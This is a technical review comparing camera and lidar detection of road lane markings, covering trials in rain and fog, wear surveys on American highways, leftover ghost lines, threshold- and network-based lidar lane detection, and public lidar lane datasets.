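These two averages measure different things. Contrast compares the line with the road, whereas intensity is the strength of the line's return alone. If a line and the asphalt around it both lost 84% of their intensity, the ratio between them would stay the same, as long as the line's return was still strong enough to detect.

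The difference between lidar and cameras matters most in fog. Fog weakens the returns from paint and asphalt by about the same fraction, so it should shorten a lidar's range before it removes the line's contrast. In a camera image, fog reduces contrast directly by adding scattered light to the whole picture. A film of water on the road stops the beads in the paint from reflecting light back to its source. The averages combine rain with fog, so they don't show how much of the loss came from each.

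Water's absorption of the laser light was probably a minor factor, since Swarco's *ZKW Group GmbH* gives the wavelength as 905 nm. Swarco's *High-Quality Road Markings Yield Higher Visibility for Driver Assistance Systems* (2021) lists R_L values for the eight materials of 59–648 when dry and 35–120 when wet. If the same material had the highest R_L in both conditions, its value fell by 81% when wet, close to the average loss of lidar intensity.

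White tape and structured plastic with premium beads gave the strongest responses overall, and a greyish paint that imitated severe wear gave the weakest. Orange paint returned more laser light when dry than expected from its R_L, perhaps because its pigment absorbs visible light but little infrared.

Premium beads clearly improved camera contrast in rain and fog, but Burghardt and colleagues found no such improvement in lidar intensity. In its account of the trial, Swarco claims markedly better results for premium beads in wet conditions but does not separate the camera and lidar results. The published lidar finding fits the optics better, because premium beads have only a slight optical advantage under water.

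Better drainage and beads with a much higher refractive index might still help a lidar in the wet. Burghardt, Chistov and colleagues (2023), in *Visibility of flat line and structured road markings for machine vision*, tested drainage in wet conditions and glare at night. According to Swarco's *Visible Road Markings for the Mobility of the Future* (2022), the test marking was a pedestrian crossing at St. Valentin. Half of the crossing was flat with ordinary beads and half was structured with premium beads, and the team put all of it under water several times.

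Swarco reports that the lidar sometimes failed to detect the flat half when it was wet, with or without glare. Both sensors detected the structured half in every test. Swarco gives no detection rates, and the tests again changed texture and beads together.

Sensors mounted low on a car may record fewer points from textured markings. Zhao and colleagues note that the lidar in the crossing trial was only 0.6 m above the ground and recorded fewer points from the structured marking than from the flat one. They suspect that the lumps hid some of the beads from the beam. In their own trial, with the sensor at 1.8 m, the structured line gave more points than the flat one.

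3M tested the second option, high-index beads. *High Performance Pavement Markings Enhancing Human, Camera and LiDAR Detection* (Tshabangu and Nuyttens, 2023) describes lidar tests at the University of Applied Sciences in Dresden, where Eckelmann and colleagues also worked. One test compared markings when dry and when immersed in water. Beads with a refractive index of 1.7 returned the laser light only when dry, while a mixture of 1.9 and 2.4 beads returned it in both conditions.

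This matches the optical prediction. In another test on the same site, the high-index marking gave stronger returns than ordinary paint and was detectable from farther away. The paper describes these as small tests and gives neither the water depth nor the number of runs, so they are better evidence for the principle than for any particular performance figure.

### Light rain on the motorway

Biermeier and colleagues' night/wet survey is the best available comparison of camera and lidar on the same wet lines. Rain fell at about 1 mm per hour during the runs, after 15 minutes at 2 mm per hour. They call this heavy drizzle or light rain. The table gives the average contrast for white markings at night.

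| Marking and sensor | Dry | Wet | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, lidar | 3.19 | 0.67 | 79% |
| Flat, camera | 4.98 | 1.16 | 77% |
| Structured, lidar | 2.00 | 0.79 | 61% |
| Structured, camera | 4.87 | 3.98 | 18% |

The paper concludes that camera contrast in wet conditions was three to five times lidar contrast, but its averages give a ratio of 5 for structured markings and only 1.7 for flat ones.

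The wet lidar figures probably overstate the contrast between marking and road. The researchers drew a box around each line, twice as wide as the line, and treated points brighter than the box's median as marking and the rest as road. This method produces a positive contrast even where there is no line, because the brighter half of any set of noisy readings has a higher average than the darker half. If the readings varied randomly with a standard deviation of 31% of their mean, a box of bare road would show a contrast of about 0.67, which is the wet average for flat markings.

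Individual lines support this suspicion. The flat line with the lowest R_L, 38, had the highest wet lidar contrast of the flat group, 1.01, but its dry contrast was 0.18. Rain is unlikely to have raised a worn line's contrast more than fivefold, and random variation in weak returns is a simpler explanation. The same method gave contrasts as low as 0.14 on the dry road, so the built-in error was small there.

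In wet conditions, R_L accounted for only 1% of the variation in lidar contrast among flat markings and 7% among structured ones, and neither relationship was statistically significant. Biermeier and colleagues suggest that R_L measured on a wet surface would be a better predictor. That may be so, but the contrast in wet conditions is mainly noise, which no measure of the marking can predict.

Dry R_L still accounted for 78% of the variation in the camera's wet contrast in both groups. Camera contrast rose slightly in the rain for the three structured lines with the highest R_L, probably because wet asphalt reflects headlight beams away from the car and so appears darker. Lidar contrast for the same lines fell by 57–78%.

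Camera programs sometimes struggled to pick out even a high-contrast line, because a wet road has other bright edges, such as the reflections of traffic signs. Biermeier and colleagues therefore computed a second score, which exceeds 1 when a single threshold can keep 80% of the marking's edges and reject 99% of all other edges. On the dry road at night, structured and flat markings both averaged above 20. In the rain, all eight structured markings stayed above 1, but four of the six flat ones fell below it.

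### Heavier rain and the camera

Light rain at night is a fairly mild test. In *Inadequate contrast ratio of road markings as an indicator for ADAS failure*, Certad, Olaverri-Monreal and colleagues (2024) used the sprinklers at St. Valentin to simulate rain at 35 mm per hour. They ran an open-source driver-assistance program on camera video and compared a dry stretch with the wet stretch after it. They calculated contrast as $(L_m - L_b)/(L_m + L_b)$, where $L_m$ is the luminance of the marking and $L_b$ that of the background, so it cannot exceed 1. Detection was the program's reported probability of recognising the marking.

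| Condition on the wet stretch | Marking | Contrast, dry to wet | Detection, dry to wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, rain | Flat | 0.25 to 0.06 | 88% to 71% |
| Day, rain | Structured | 0.19 to 0.09 | 76% to 81% |
| Dusk, rain and glare | Flat | 0.31 to 0.03 | 84% to 53% |
| Dusk, rain and glare | Structured | 0.45 to 0.02 | 89% to 39% |
| Night, wet road and glare | Flat | 0.24 to 0.02 | 86% to 56% |
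| Night, wet road and glare | Structured | 0.45 to 0.08 | 95% to 87% |

Structured markings kept more contrast in two of the three wet conditions. At dusk, with a lamp shining into the camera, the program did badly on both kinds of marking, and worse on the structured kind. In all three wet conditions, the second stripe ahead, more than 18 m away, was not visible in the video.

In daytime rain, the flat marking lost three quarters of its contrast, but detection fell by only 17 percentage points. The program also used other features of the scene, and a faint edge can be enough to fit a line. The researchers could not identify a minimum contrast for reliable detection. A large loss of contrast therefore makes a missed line more likely but not certain, and the same caution should apply to lidar.

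There are no matching lidar detection rates from these sprinkler runs. Swarco's *Automated Driving in Wet and Rainy Conditions* describes similar tests using a car with three lidars, but the only result it gives is an improvement of up to 30 per cent for the camera.

The 3M paper includes another camera trial on a test track near Versailles. A car from the French research institute VEDECOM recorded seven markings over several months, in ten combinations of light and weather. On wet roads at night, tape with 1.9 and 2.4 beads gave the best camera results, and white paint with ordinary beads performed poorly.

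One result from that track concerns false lines more than missed ones. Road crews use black tape without beads to hide permanent markings during roadworks. The camera ignored the tape in nearly all conditions, but when the car faced a low sun, the glossy tape shone and could pass for a real marking. If black, beadless tape produces as weak a lidar return as one would expect, this false marking would appear only to the camera. The team did not test this, because they used lidar on this track only to remove obstacles from the camera images.

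### Manufacturers and small tracks

Tomasz Burghardt works for M. Swarovski, a bead maker in the Swarco group. He is an author of both Burghardt trials, Zhao and colleagues' study, the 2024 contrast study and Biermeier and colleagues' motorway study. Two other employees of the firm are also authors of Zhao and colleagues' paper, which discloses this. The motorway paper lists Burghardt's company address but declares no conflict of interest. Tshabangu and Nuyttens work for 3M. Eckelmann and colleagues work for universities in Dresden, but 3M made the tape they tested and, according to 3M staff, was part of the research team for the lidar project there.

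Commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about claims that premium products are better, especially when a trial compares a company's best marking with a basic one. It matters less for the wet-road results, because a bead maker gains little by reporting that its premium beads gave no lidar benefit in rain or that lidar generally performs poorly on wet roads. The 2022 study by Certad and colleagues, all university researchers, supports those results, since their lidar failed in rain.

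In each of their 25 drives on a small test track, Zhao and colleagues passed the same six stripes, so they measured those stripes precisely but did not show how much one stretch of premium marking differs from another. Test tracks also have few of the ruts that hold water on public roads, and little oil, salt or spray from lorries. The motorway study covered more realistic markings, but its segments were nearly straight, its only rain was light, and the researchers timed their runs to keep other cars out of the way.

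### How much contrast the two sensors lose together

The next table puts the main results side by side. It converts the 2024 St. Valentin contrasts to the formula used on the motorway.

| Trial and condition | Marking | Camera contrast lost | Lidar loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burghardt and colleagues, rain and fog | Average of eight | 80% | 84% of intensity |
| Biermeier and colleagues, light rain at night | Flat | 77% | at least 79% of contrast |
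| Biermeier and colleagues, light rain at night | Structured | 18% | at least 61% of contrast |
| Certad and colleagues, heavy rain by day | Flat | 81% | not reported |
| Certad and colleagues, heavy rain by day | Structured | 58% | not reported |

On flat lines with ordinary beads, water reduces contrast by roughly four fifths for both sensors. At night they fail for much the same reason, because the camera needs the beads to return the headlights' light and the lidar needs them to return its own. By day the camera depends less on beads, but a film of water can cover the paint with reflections of the sky. A wet road is therefore a shared cause of error, and when neither sensor finds a line there, the lidar result adds little to the camera's.

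The results were different for structured lines. In light rain at night, the camera kept most of its contrast but the lidar lost most of its, so the camera would often detect a real line that the lidar missed. A program that treated the lidar's miss as evidence of tampering would then give less weight to the camera on the wet roads where it is the better sensor.

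## Surveys of worn markings on public roads

Trials on test tracks mostly use lines that are new or in a known condition. On public roads, tyres, salt and snowploughs wear lines down, so a lidar that detects a line easily in its first summer may not detect it reliably in its third. Several American surveys have measured this decline, mainly because highway agencies want to know when to repaint. Their results also give a rough idea of how often lidar would fail to confirm a genuine line on a road nobody has tampered with.

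### Three years on US-23

The longest record comes from Michigan, where the state's transportation department laid new markings on about 24 km of US-23 in each direction. A research team drove the test sections 210 times between 2018 and 2020 and covered 4,719 km, 73% of it in clear, dry weather and 6% in rain or snow. The markings used four materials: polyurea (a multi-component liquid coating), HPS-8 (a hybrid of thermoplastic and acrylic resin), sprayed thermoplastic and preformed tape. Crews set some lines into shallow grooves, out of reach of plough blades, and laid others on the surface.

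The team's car had an eight-beam, 905 nm lidar on its roof, tilted 7° downwards. A person picked a starting point for each line, and a program followed the line from there and collected every reading within 10 cm of its centre. The study therefore measured the brightness of lines whose locations were already known, which is easier than finding them.

The collection band was 20 cm wide and the widest line 15 cm, so some of the readings came from bare road. On dry road without markings, 99% of readings were 27 or lower on the 0–255 scale. The team therefore counted readings of 30 and above as marking and discarded the rest. Most marking readings fell between 30 and 50, and the team combined them into a detectability score:

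$$\text{score} = 0.5\sum_{V=30}^{50}(V-29)\,F_V$$

Here $F_V$ is the frequency of the reading $V$. If the frequencies are fractions that add up to 1, a score of 5 means an average reading of 39 and a score of 2.5 means an average of 34, so a 13% drop in brightness halves the score. Scoring this way is reasonable because a detector depends on how much brighter the line is than the road, but it makes the decline look steeper than the raw readings would. The cut-off may also hide some wear, because a point that fades below 30 is left out of the calculation.

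The cut-off would work less well for a program that had to search the whole road. A lane is about 25 times as wide as a line, so if 1% of the lane's readings passed the cut-off, they would equal a quarter of all the readings from the line. They would probably be scattered instead of in a row, which would help the program tell them from the line, but a single sweep of an eight-beam sensor gives few points for making that distinction.

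The table shows how much each solid line's score fell. The second-year figures are less certain because the team made only a few drives in 2020.

| Solid line | Position | Loss, 2018–19 | Loss, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyurea | Recessed | 1.12 | 0.15 |
| Polyurea, wet-reflective | Recessed | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| Polyurea, wet-reflective | Surface | 2.49 | 0.76 |
| HPS-8 | Recessed | 0.84 | 1.02 |
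| HPS-8, wet-reflective | Recessed | 1.41 | 0.87 |
| HPS-8, wet-reflective | Surface | 1.14 | 1.02 |

Recessed polyurea lost an average of 0.74 points a year, and recessed HPS-8 lost 1.04. Preformed tape stayed at about 5.0 throughout, and sprayed thermoplastic fell from 4.14 to 3.10. Some of the difference could be due to position, because the tape and thermoplastic were broken lines between lanes and the polyurea and HPS-8 were solid lines.

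The team concluded that surface lines wear faster than recessed ones, and gave yearly losses of 0.76 points for polyurea and 1.02 for HPS-8, but these figures cover only the second year. Over both years, surface polyurea lost 1.63 points a year, nearly twice as much as recessed polyurea. Surface HPS-8 lost 1.08 points a year, slightly less than the 1.14 lost by recessed HPS-8. The groove seems to have protected the polyurea and done little for the HPS-8, but the evidence for both is weak because each combination had only about one test section.

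Plain HPS-8 fell from 3.59 to 1.73 during the study. At that rate, it would have become indistinguishable from the road in about two more years.

On fully wet pavement, the team could not extract any markings from the lidar data, even the wet-reflective lines, which contain ceramic elements as well as glass beads. The lines and the road gave similar readings. People could still see the lines clearly. Human eyes and cameras differ, but this result agrees with the motorway runs in light rain, where the camera kept more contrast than the lidar. The team avoided heavy rain and snow, so wet roads probably make up more than 6% of ordinary driving in Michigan.

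### Lidar as a stand-in for a retroreflectometer

Most other surveys compare lidar intensity with R_L. Their practical purpose is to help American road agencies maintain the minimum levels of R_L set by a rule in the Federal Register (2022), which are based on what drivers need at night. The minimum is 50 on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more, and 100 is recommended at 70 mph or more. Agencies had until September 2026 to adopt a method for meeting the minimum. A mobile retroreflectometer measures one line at a time, whereas a lidar van can cover several lanes in one pass.

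In *Leveraging LiDAR Intensity to Evaluate Roadway Pavement Markings*, Mahlberg, Cheng and colleagues (2021) surveyed 70 miles of US-52 and US-41 in Indiana. A van with four lidars drove at about 50 mph, followed by a car with a retroreflectometer. The researchers averaged both sets of readings over 0.01-mile (about 16 m) stretches. They fitted a straight line to the averages and calculated R², the share of the variation in one set that the other accounts for.

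On US-41, R² was 0.87 for the right edge line and 0.63 for the broken centre line. Adding data from US-52 reduced these values to 0.75 and 0.50. Repair crews on US-52 had sealed cracks along and across the markings, and the sealant covered parts of the lines.

The lidars themselves contributed little of the scatter, since readings from the front-left and rear-left sensors, which were the same model, agreed with an R² of 0.95. Wavelength does not seem to explain much of it either. Measuring in infrared with the retroreflectometer on US-41 changed R² only from 0.87 to 0.86 for the edge line and from 0.63 to 0.66 for the centre line. For white lines, the exclusion of infrared light from R_L therefore seems to matter less in practice than it might in theory. Differences in viewing angle and small errors in matching the two vehicles' positions are more likely causes of the scatter.

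Brinster and colleagues extended the work to 26 data sets over 528 lane miles, all on dry roads. *Development and Validation of a Methodology to Estimate Retroreflectivity of Pavement Markings* (Mohammadi, Medina and Rashidi, 2025) used lidar data that a contractor had already collected on Utah freeways. The table reports root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical difference between estimated and measured R_L.

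| Survey | Lines | R² | Error in R_L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahlberg and colleagues | US-41, white edge and centre lines | 0.63–0.87 | not reported |
| Brinster and colleagues | 26 data sets, including tape | 0.74–0.76 | 242–259 |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Edge lines on two freeways | 0.31–0.94 | 20–110 |

An error of 242 is more than twice the recommended minimum for a fast road. On that figure alone, lidar could distinguish good tape from paint but could not show whether a painted line met the minimum. The error is probably smaller for dull lines, because the tape readings were higher and more scattered. Mohammadi and colleagues found this pattern in Utah, with errors nearer 20 for low R_L and nearer 110 for high R_L.

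The Utah errors are also smaller because the researchers removed outliers and fitted a separate model to each line on each freeway. When they combined the two directions of Interstate 84, their simpler model's error for the left edge line was 92, compared with 58 for eastbound alone and 68 for westbound alone. A car that applied one brightness threshold everywhere would have the same problem on a larger scale.

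They did better at the simpler task of judging whether a line was above or below a minimum. Their program was right for over 90% of individual points on some lines, and for up to 100% of segments about a mile long. However, it used a colour value and the marking material as well as intensity, and a cross-check that relied on colour would be less independent of the camera.

In a thesis on the Indiana work, Brinster says that lidar is an excellent screening tool but that agencies should still use a retroreflectometer to enforce contracts.

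### Beads go before pigment

Most of the beads in a painted line are at its surface, where tyres and plough blades reach them first. Brinster and colleagues report that ordinary paint and beads typically last one season where ploughs run regularly, while recessed durable markings can last several years. Mohammadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which some markings lost 33–40% of their retroreflectivity (R_L) in the first year.

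The pigment lies throughout the binder, so it lasts longer than the glass beads. A line that has lost its beads can still look white to a camera in daylight, because the sun and sky light it from above and the camera needs only diffuse reflection. Lidar depends on the beads, because plain paint sends little light back to the sensor when the beam hits the road at a shallow angle.

The two worn lines on the German motorway fit this account. Biermeier and colleagues measured a daytime brightness (Qd) of at least 124 for every white line they tested, above the 104 at which German guidelines recommend renewal. Under diffuse light, the two worn lines were more than three times as bright as the pavement beside them, but they barely stood out in the lidar data.

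Even without beads, white paint should return a clearly stronger lidar signal than dark asphalt. Texture may explain why these lines did not. When a beam hits the road at a shallow angle, smooth paint reflects much of it forward, away from the sensor, while rough asphalt scatters more of it back.

A marking could meet the federal minimum and still be hard for lidar to detect. The linear fit by Biermeier and colleagues to dry, flat markings predicts a lidar contrast of about 0.6 at an R_L of 50 and 1.3 at 100. The fit overestimates contrast at the worn end, predicting just over 0.4 for the two worn markings, more than twice what the lidar measured. Regulators based the minimum on human drivers, though they expected better markings to help automated vehicles too.

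A line can be dim even when it is new. On a 10-mile loop in West Lafayette, Indiana, Brinster and colleagues found new thermoplastic in which a crew had not embedded the beads deeply enough. A plough had apparently also scraped off one edge. On Interstate 74, stretches of new tape came away from the road and left empty grooves, which crews later filled with paint.

Indiana pays about $30,150 a mile for white tape and $1,425 for white paint, which makes ordinary paint hard to avoid. Of the more than 29,000 lane miles the state maintains, about 3,900 have recessed thermoplastic or epoxy, and about 800, less than 3%, have recessed tape, the material lidar detects best. Most of the rest presumably has paint, which will be dullest in late winter, before crews repaint it. Lidar would then miss markings along long stretches of particular roads at particular times of year, which matters for false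 alarms.

### Lines that crews removed or covered

Road crews also create false lines by accident. When they remove old markings to move a lane, the traces left behind are called ghost lines or phantom markings. *Stress and removability of temporary pavement marking*, a German report, lists scraps of marking, leftover mesh and primer among the residues. *Demarkability of road marking tapes*, from Germany's federal highway research institute (BASt), adds that milling off the residue can damage the surface.

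In Traffic Technology Today's *Highways England aiming to solve the problem of ghost road markings*, a manager at the agency says ghost lines can confuse both drivers and autonomous vehicles. Wisconsin's transportation department (WisDOT) includes full removal of unneeded markings in its guidance for automated vehicles, but warns that the scars from removal can be a challenge.

Hurwitz, Jashami and colleagues (2024), in *Removing Residual Lane Markings to Reduce Driver Confusion*, filmed traffic at five sites in Oregon to see how often drivers departed from the correct lines. They also showed road videos to 40 people and tracked their eyes. In all weather and light, participants looked more often at the traces of lines that crews had removed with high-pressure water than at the traces of lines removed by grinding. The study concerned human drivers and includes no lidar measurements, so it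 shows only that the traces are conspicuous in visible light.

In principle, lidar should help distinguish a painted marking from the scar left where one was completely removed. Complete removal takes away the beads along with the paint, so the scar should reflect diffusely, much like the road around it. Lidar is less helpful when removal is incomplete, because any beads left in the residue can still return the laser light.

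The closest thing to a lidar measurement of such leftover markings comes from Interstate 74. Brinster and colleagues examined dashcam images of eight places where the readings for tape were unusually low. At three, the tape needed maintenance. The other five were at bridges, where the road changes from asphalt to concrete and crews had laid new tape without fully removing the old paint. The researchers attribute the low average to the mixture of tape and old paint. If so, the old paint was still bright enough for their program to count it as part of the marking. Where a lane had moved, lidar might then match the camera's detection of an obsolete line.

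Painted-over tape on the Indiana cycle path still gave a lidar return, though a weaker one. The study was concerned with crews who repaint tape by mistake, so the covering was probably ordinary line paint, which would give a return of its own. The result is therefore limited evidence about lines under black masking paint, which could behave quite differently.

Roadworks can leave two sets of genuine lines on the road at once. In Germany, temporary yellow markings take priority over permanent white ones, but lidar intensity does not record colour, so it cannot be used to apply this rule. The yellow tapes that Biermeier and colleagues measured had R_L values of 35–62, and a white line in good condition nearby would probably give a stronger lidar return. In West Lafayette, by contrast, temporary tape gave higher readings than any other marking on the loop. Brightness therefore does not reliably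 indicate which line a car should follow.

### Honest disagreement

Estimating how often a camera and lidar would disagree on an untouched road requires results from both sensors for the same lines. Most of these surveys compared lidar with a retroreflectometer and used camera images only to explain odd readings. Biermeier and colleagues measured the lines with both camera and lidar. By day on a dry road, all 14 white lines had camera contrasts above 0.5, but the two worn ones had very little contrast in lidar. This rate of one line in seven isn't an estimate for German motorways in general, because the researchers chose the segments for their variety of materials and wear.

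Cameras can also detect apparent markings that lidar does not. In daylight, the edges of asphalt patches were strong enough that a camera program could mistake them for the edges of markings, and at night the same patch disappeared from the image. Biermeier and colleagues give no lidar reading for the patch. If it left no bright stripe in the lidar data, the repair crew would have unintentionally made a mark that only the camera detects.

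Averages over long stretches of road can hide gaps in the line that a car would encounter. At 100 km/h, a car takes 29 seconds to cross a half-mile stretch, the unit that Brinster and colleagues used to separate tape from paint. The line could be missing for several of those seconds without changing the average much. A car crosses the 16 m stretches that Mahlberg and colleagues used in about 0.6 seconds, which is much closer to the time in which a steering error develops.

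Unlike an ordinary car, a survey van can also combine many sweeps using precise navigation and process the data afterwards. The program that Mahlberg and colleagues used started from roughly the brightest 5% of points in each block of road, then discarded those that did not form a line. A car has to decide within a fraction of a second, often from one sensor, so it is likely to miss a larger share of lines than a survey van does.

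Surveys that pair camera and lidar data could measure how often lidar fails to confirm a real line, by material, season and weather. They cannot show how lidar responds to a patch designed to mislead a camera, because ordinary wear does not produce such patches. The average failure rate also does not apply to an attacker who can choose where to place a false line. On a stretch where lidar no longer detects the real lines, the lack of a lidar match would not distinguish the false line from them.

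## Lidar lane datasets and detection methods

Unlike a survey team, a car has to find lane lines as it drives. Older programs do this with a fixed sequence of rules. Newer ones use neural networks trained on scans in which people or other programs have marked the lines. Researchers can compare methods on public datasets of these scans, but the scores show less than they first seem to about how often lidar detects real paint.

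### Finding a line with fixed rules

The program that Certad and colleagues wrote for their 64-beam Ouster lidar is a typical rule-based method. It first discards most of the data, keeping only the 30 lowest beams and a horizontal slice of the scene 1 m thick. It then searches for the road surface with RANSAC (random sample consensus), which picks a few points at random, computes the plane through them and counts how many other points lie close to it, in this case within 30 cm. After many tries, it keeps the plane with the most points near it, so a few points on cars or bushes can't tilt the plane.

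A tolerance of 30 cm also includes kerbs and pavements, so the program estimates which way the surface faces at each point and groups neighbouring points whose directions differ by less than 2°. *ACZ-GSeg* (2026), a newer method for finding the ground, also uses intensity. It assumes that intensity changes smoothly across the ground, and treats a point as less certain if its intensity differs too much from that of its neighbours. Lane markings could cause problems for this rule, because intensity jumps suddenly at the edge of a beaded line.

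The next step separates paint from road by brightness. Certad and colleagues use Otsu's method, which tries every threshold $t$ and keeps the one that maximises

$$\sigma_b^2(t) = \omega_R\,\omega_M\,(\mu_R - \mu_M)^2$$

where $\omega_R$ and $\omega_M$ are the shares of points below and above the threshold, and $\mu_R$ and $\mu_M$ are the average readings of those two groups. A threshold scores well if it separates two groups with very different averages and neither group is tiny.

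Otsu's method picks the threshold that maximizes the variance between two classes, and it can fail when paint is worn because lane lines cover little of the road. Suppose 3% of the points in a scan line fall on paint, and the asphalt readings average 10 with a standard deviation of 5. If the paint reads 60, a threshold between paint and asphalt gives a between-class variance of about 73, and one through the middle of the asphalt readings gives about 28, so the method finds the paint. If worn paint reads 25, those values become less than 10 and about 19, so the method would treat the brighter half of the asphalt as paint.

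Certad and colleagues guard against this by starting the search at the mean reading plus the variance. The standard deviation would make more sense, since variance is in squared units. Otsu's method returns a threshold even when there is no line, so the later steps have to reject false candidates by their shape.

*K-Lane* (Paek, Kong and Wijaya, 2021) compares its neural network with a simpler rule-based program. After thresholding, the program uses DBSCAN, a clustering method that groups points with enough close neighbours and discards isolated ones. It then fits a straight line to each group. Certad and colleagues skip the clustering and run RANSAC again to find the straight line with the most bright points within 15 cm. Their program then removes those points and repeats the search for up to ten lines.

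Straight lines model lane markings reasonably well on a motorway but poorly on tight bends, because a straight strip 30 cm wide can contain only about $\sqrt{8 \times 0.3\,r}$ metres of a bend of radius $r$. That is 49 m when the radius is 1,000 m, but 10 m when it is 45 m, as in the tightest bend on Certad and colleagues' test track. They plan to fit arcs instead of straight lines.

### Correcting intensity before the threshold

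Certad and colleagues set a separate threshold for each laser to allow for differences between them. Cheng, Patel and colleagues instead correct the readings in *LiDAR-based Lane Marking Extraction through Intensity Thresholding and Deep Learning Approaches* (2020).

One method for calibrating lidar intensity divides a short stretch of road into cells 12 to 30 cm across and records which lasers hit each cell. To correct a reading of 40 from one laser, for example, the program finds every cell where that laser read 40 and averages the other lasers' readings in those cells. If the average is 55, it replaces that laser's readings of 40 with 55. The method needs no calibration target, only a stretch of road that several lasers have scanned.

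Making the lasers consistent with each other doesn't correct for distance or angle. *Super LiDAR Intensity for Robotic Perception* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for both, starting from the law for diffuse surfaces and adding a factor for weak readings very close to the sensor.

Gao and colleagues correct for angle by dividing each reading by the cosine of the angle between the beam and the perpendicular to the road. For a sensor 1.8 m above the road, this multiplies a reading at 40 m by about 22. Bare asphalt may need roughly that much correction, but a good retroreflector does not, so a beaded line would look brighter with distance. The contrast between the line and the asphalt beside it would stay the same, because both readings are multiplied by the same factor. Their network also learns an adjustment for each pixel, which may reduce the over-correction.

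Cheng and colleagues tested their correction on Indiana highways using a van with four lidars. Their thresholding program kept the brightest 5% of points, then removed noise. They also trained two copies of U-Net, a neural network commonly used on images, on images made from the intensity data. People labelled 400 training images for one copy, and the corrected thresholding program labelled 1,183 for the other. The table gives precision, recall and F1 score on 174 hand-labelled test images.

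| Method | Asphalt: precision / recall / F1 | Concrete: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, raw intensity | 83.8 / 68.3 / 72.9% | 84.4 / 57.9 / 65.9% |
| Threshold, corrected intensity | 81.1 / 78.5 / 77.9% | 87.1 / 69.7 / 76.0% |
| U-Net, manual labels | 57.5 / 99.3 / 72.0% | 63.8 / 98.5 / 77.1% |
| U-Net, automatic labels | 80.3 / 92.0 / 84.9% | 88.1 / 83.3 / 85.1% |

Raw thresholding did worst on concrete, which is usually paler than asphalt. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which concrete was on average 1.77 times as bright as asphalt. At that ratio, a line four times as bright as asphalt would be only 2.3 times as bright as concrete. The correction raised recall by 10 to 12 percentage points on both surfaces, a larger change than the drop in false detections on concrete, which Cheng and colleagues describe as its main benefit.

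The U-Net trained on manual labels found nearly all the paint, but over 40% of what it marked on asphalt was wrong. It was trained on about a third as many images as the one trained on automatic labels, so the comparison doesn't show that automatic labels are better than manual ones.

### Why a network relates distant parts of a line

Paek and colleagues, at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology, designed a network called LLDN-GFC (lidar lane detection network utilizing global feature correlator) for their K-Lane dataset. The network first turns the point cloud into a bird's-eye-view image, in which each pixel stores the height, intensity and reflectivity of the points in it. Lane lines in this view are parallel and have the same width at every distance, whereas in a camera image they narrow and converge.

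An ordinary image network then reduces the map to a grid of cells 16 cm wide and 32 cm long. A lane line is about one cell wide on this grid but can be a hundred cells long, and many of its cells may fall between scan lines and contain no laser points. A single bright cell could be a line, litter or noise, but a line is more likely if there are other bright cells much farther along the same path.

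Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, are not very good at using this evidence. Each layer typically combines a cell with its immediate neighbours, so linking two points 30 m apart would take about 94 layers. Designers can reduce that number by repeatedly merging cells, but after three halvings of the resolution a cell is 1.3 m wide, eight times the width of the line, and the network starts to lose the line's exact position.

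LLDN-GFC instead uses self-attention, the mechanism behind Transformer networks, which compares every part of the map with every other part from the first layer onwards. It divides the grid into patches of 8 by 8 cells, about 1.3 m wide and 2.6 m long. For each patch $i$ it computes three lists of numbers: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The patch's new description is a weighted average of all the values:

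$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. The weight $w_{ij}$ is large when the query of patch $i$ matches the key of patch $j$, however far apart the patches are. During training, the network learns queries and keys that produce useful matches. Paek and colleagues plotted the weights and found that they were concentrated on patches that contained lane lines.

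After three rounds of this, the network unpacks each patch into its original cells. For each cell, it predicts the probability that a lane line is present and, separately, which lane line it is. It processes 11.6 sweeps a second on a desktop graphics card, just fast enough for a lidar that turns ten times a second.

The design helped most in heavy traffic. When other vehicles hid four or more lines, LLDN-GFC's F1 score was 75.9%, compared with 69.3% for the best convolutional network in the main comparison. Across all conditions, the gap was smaller, with scores of 82.1% and 78.0%. Using patches of 16 by 16 cells lowered LLDN-GFC's overall score to 80.2%.

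### Four public datasets

Three other public datasets have lane-line labels for lidar. *Advancements in 3D Lane Detection Using LiDAR Point Clouds* (Zhao, Heng and colleagues, 2023) introduced LiSV-3DLane, which covers the road all around the car. *Pandar128 dataset for lane line detection* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) describes a dataset recorded in Germany. The Waymo Open Dataset includes "lane marker" among its 23 object and surface classes.

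| Dataset | Lidar | Sweeps | Light and weather | Labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Lane | Ouster, 64 beams | 15,382 | Day and night; no weather categories | People draw lines through bright points |
| LiSV-3DLane | Velodyne, 128 beams | 20,025 | Day and night; sun, cloud and rain | Specialists mark points on each line, and a program adds more |
| Pandar128 | Pandar128, 128 beams | About 34,800 | Day; sun, cloud and rain | Visible lines only, as labelled points and as connected line segments |
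| Waymo | 64 beams | 230,000 | Day and night; rain, snow and fog | A class for each point |

The Waymo figures come from Beránek and colleagues, whose comparison of the datasets contains errors. It lists LiSV-3DLane with 64 beams and no rain. It also lists rain and fog for K-Lane, whose own thirteen categories of driving conditions don't include weather. The 230,000 figure may be the size of Waymo's whole collection rather than the number of sweeps with lane-marker labels.

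Consecutive sweeps show nearly the same stretch of road, so the number of sweeps in a dataset is a poor guide to its variety. K-Lane's sweeps come from only 15 drives, and LiSV-3DLane's come from 1,003. Pandar128 consists of 29 one-minute drives, 24 of them on highways. Of the 29, 22 were recorded in sunshine and five in rain. The papers on these three datasets don't give the markings' retroreflectivity (R_L) or age, so their scores can't show how wear affects detection.

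### What the scores measure

On K-Lane, LLDN-GFC scored 82.1%, compared with 26.4% for Paek and colleagues' rule-based program. LLDN-GFC scored 82.2% by day and 82.0% at night, which is good evidence that darkness makes little difference to lidar. Paek and colleagues note that the scores of three camera networks fell by 19–22% between day and night, though on different data.

The rule-based program failed when vehicles hid the lines. Paek and colleagues also show a false line where a strong light illuminated the road. This failure is unexpected because lidar supplies its own light, and a single example can't establish that the strong light caused it.

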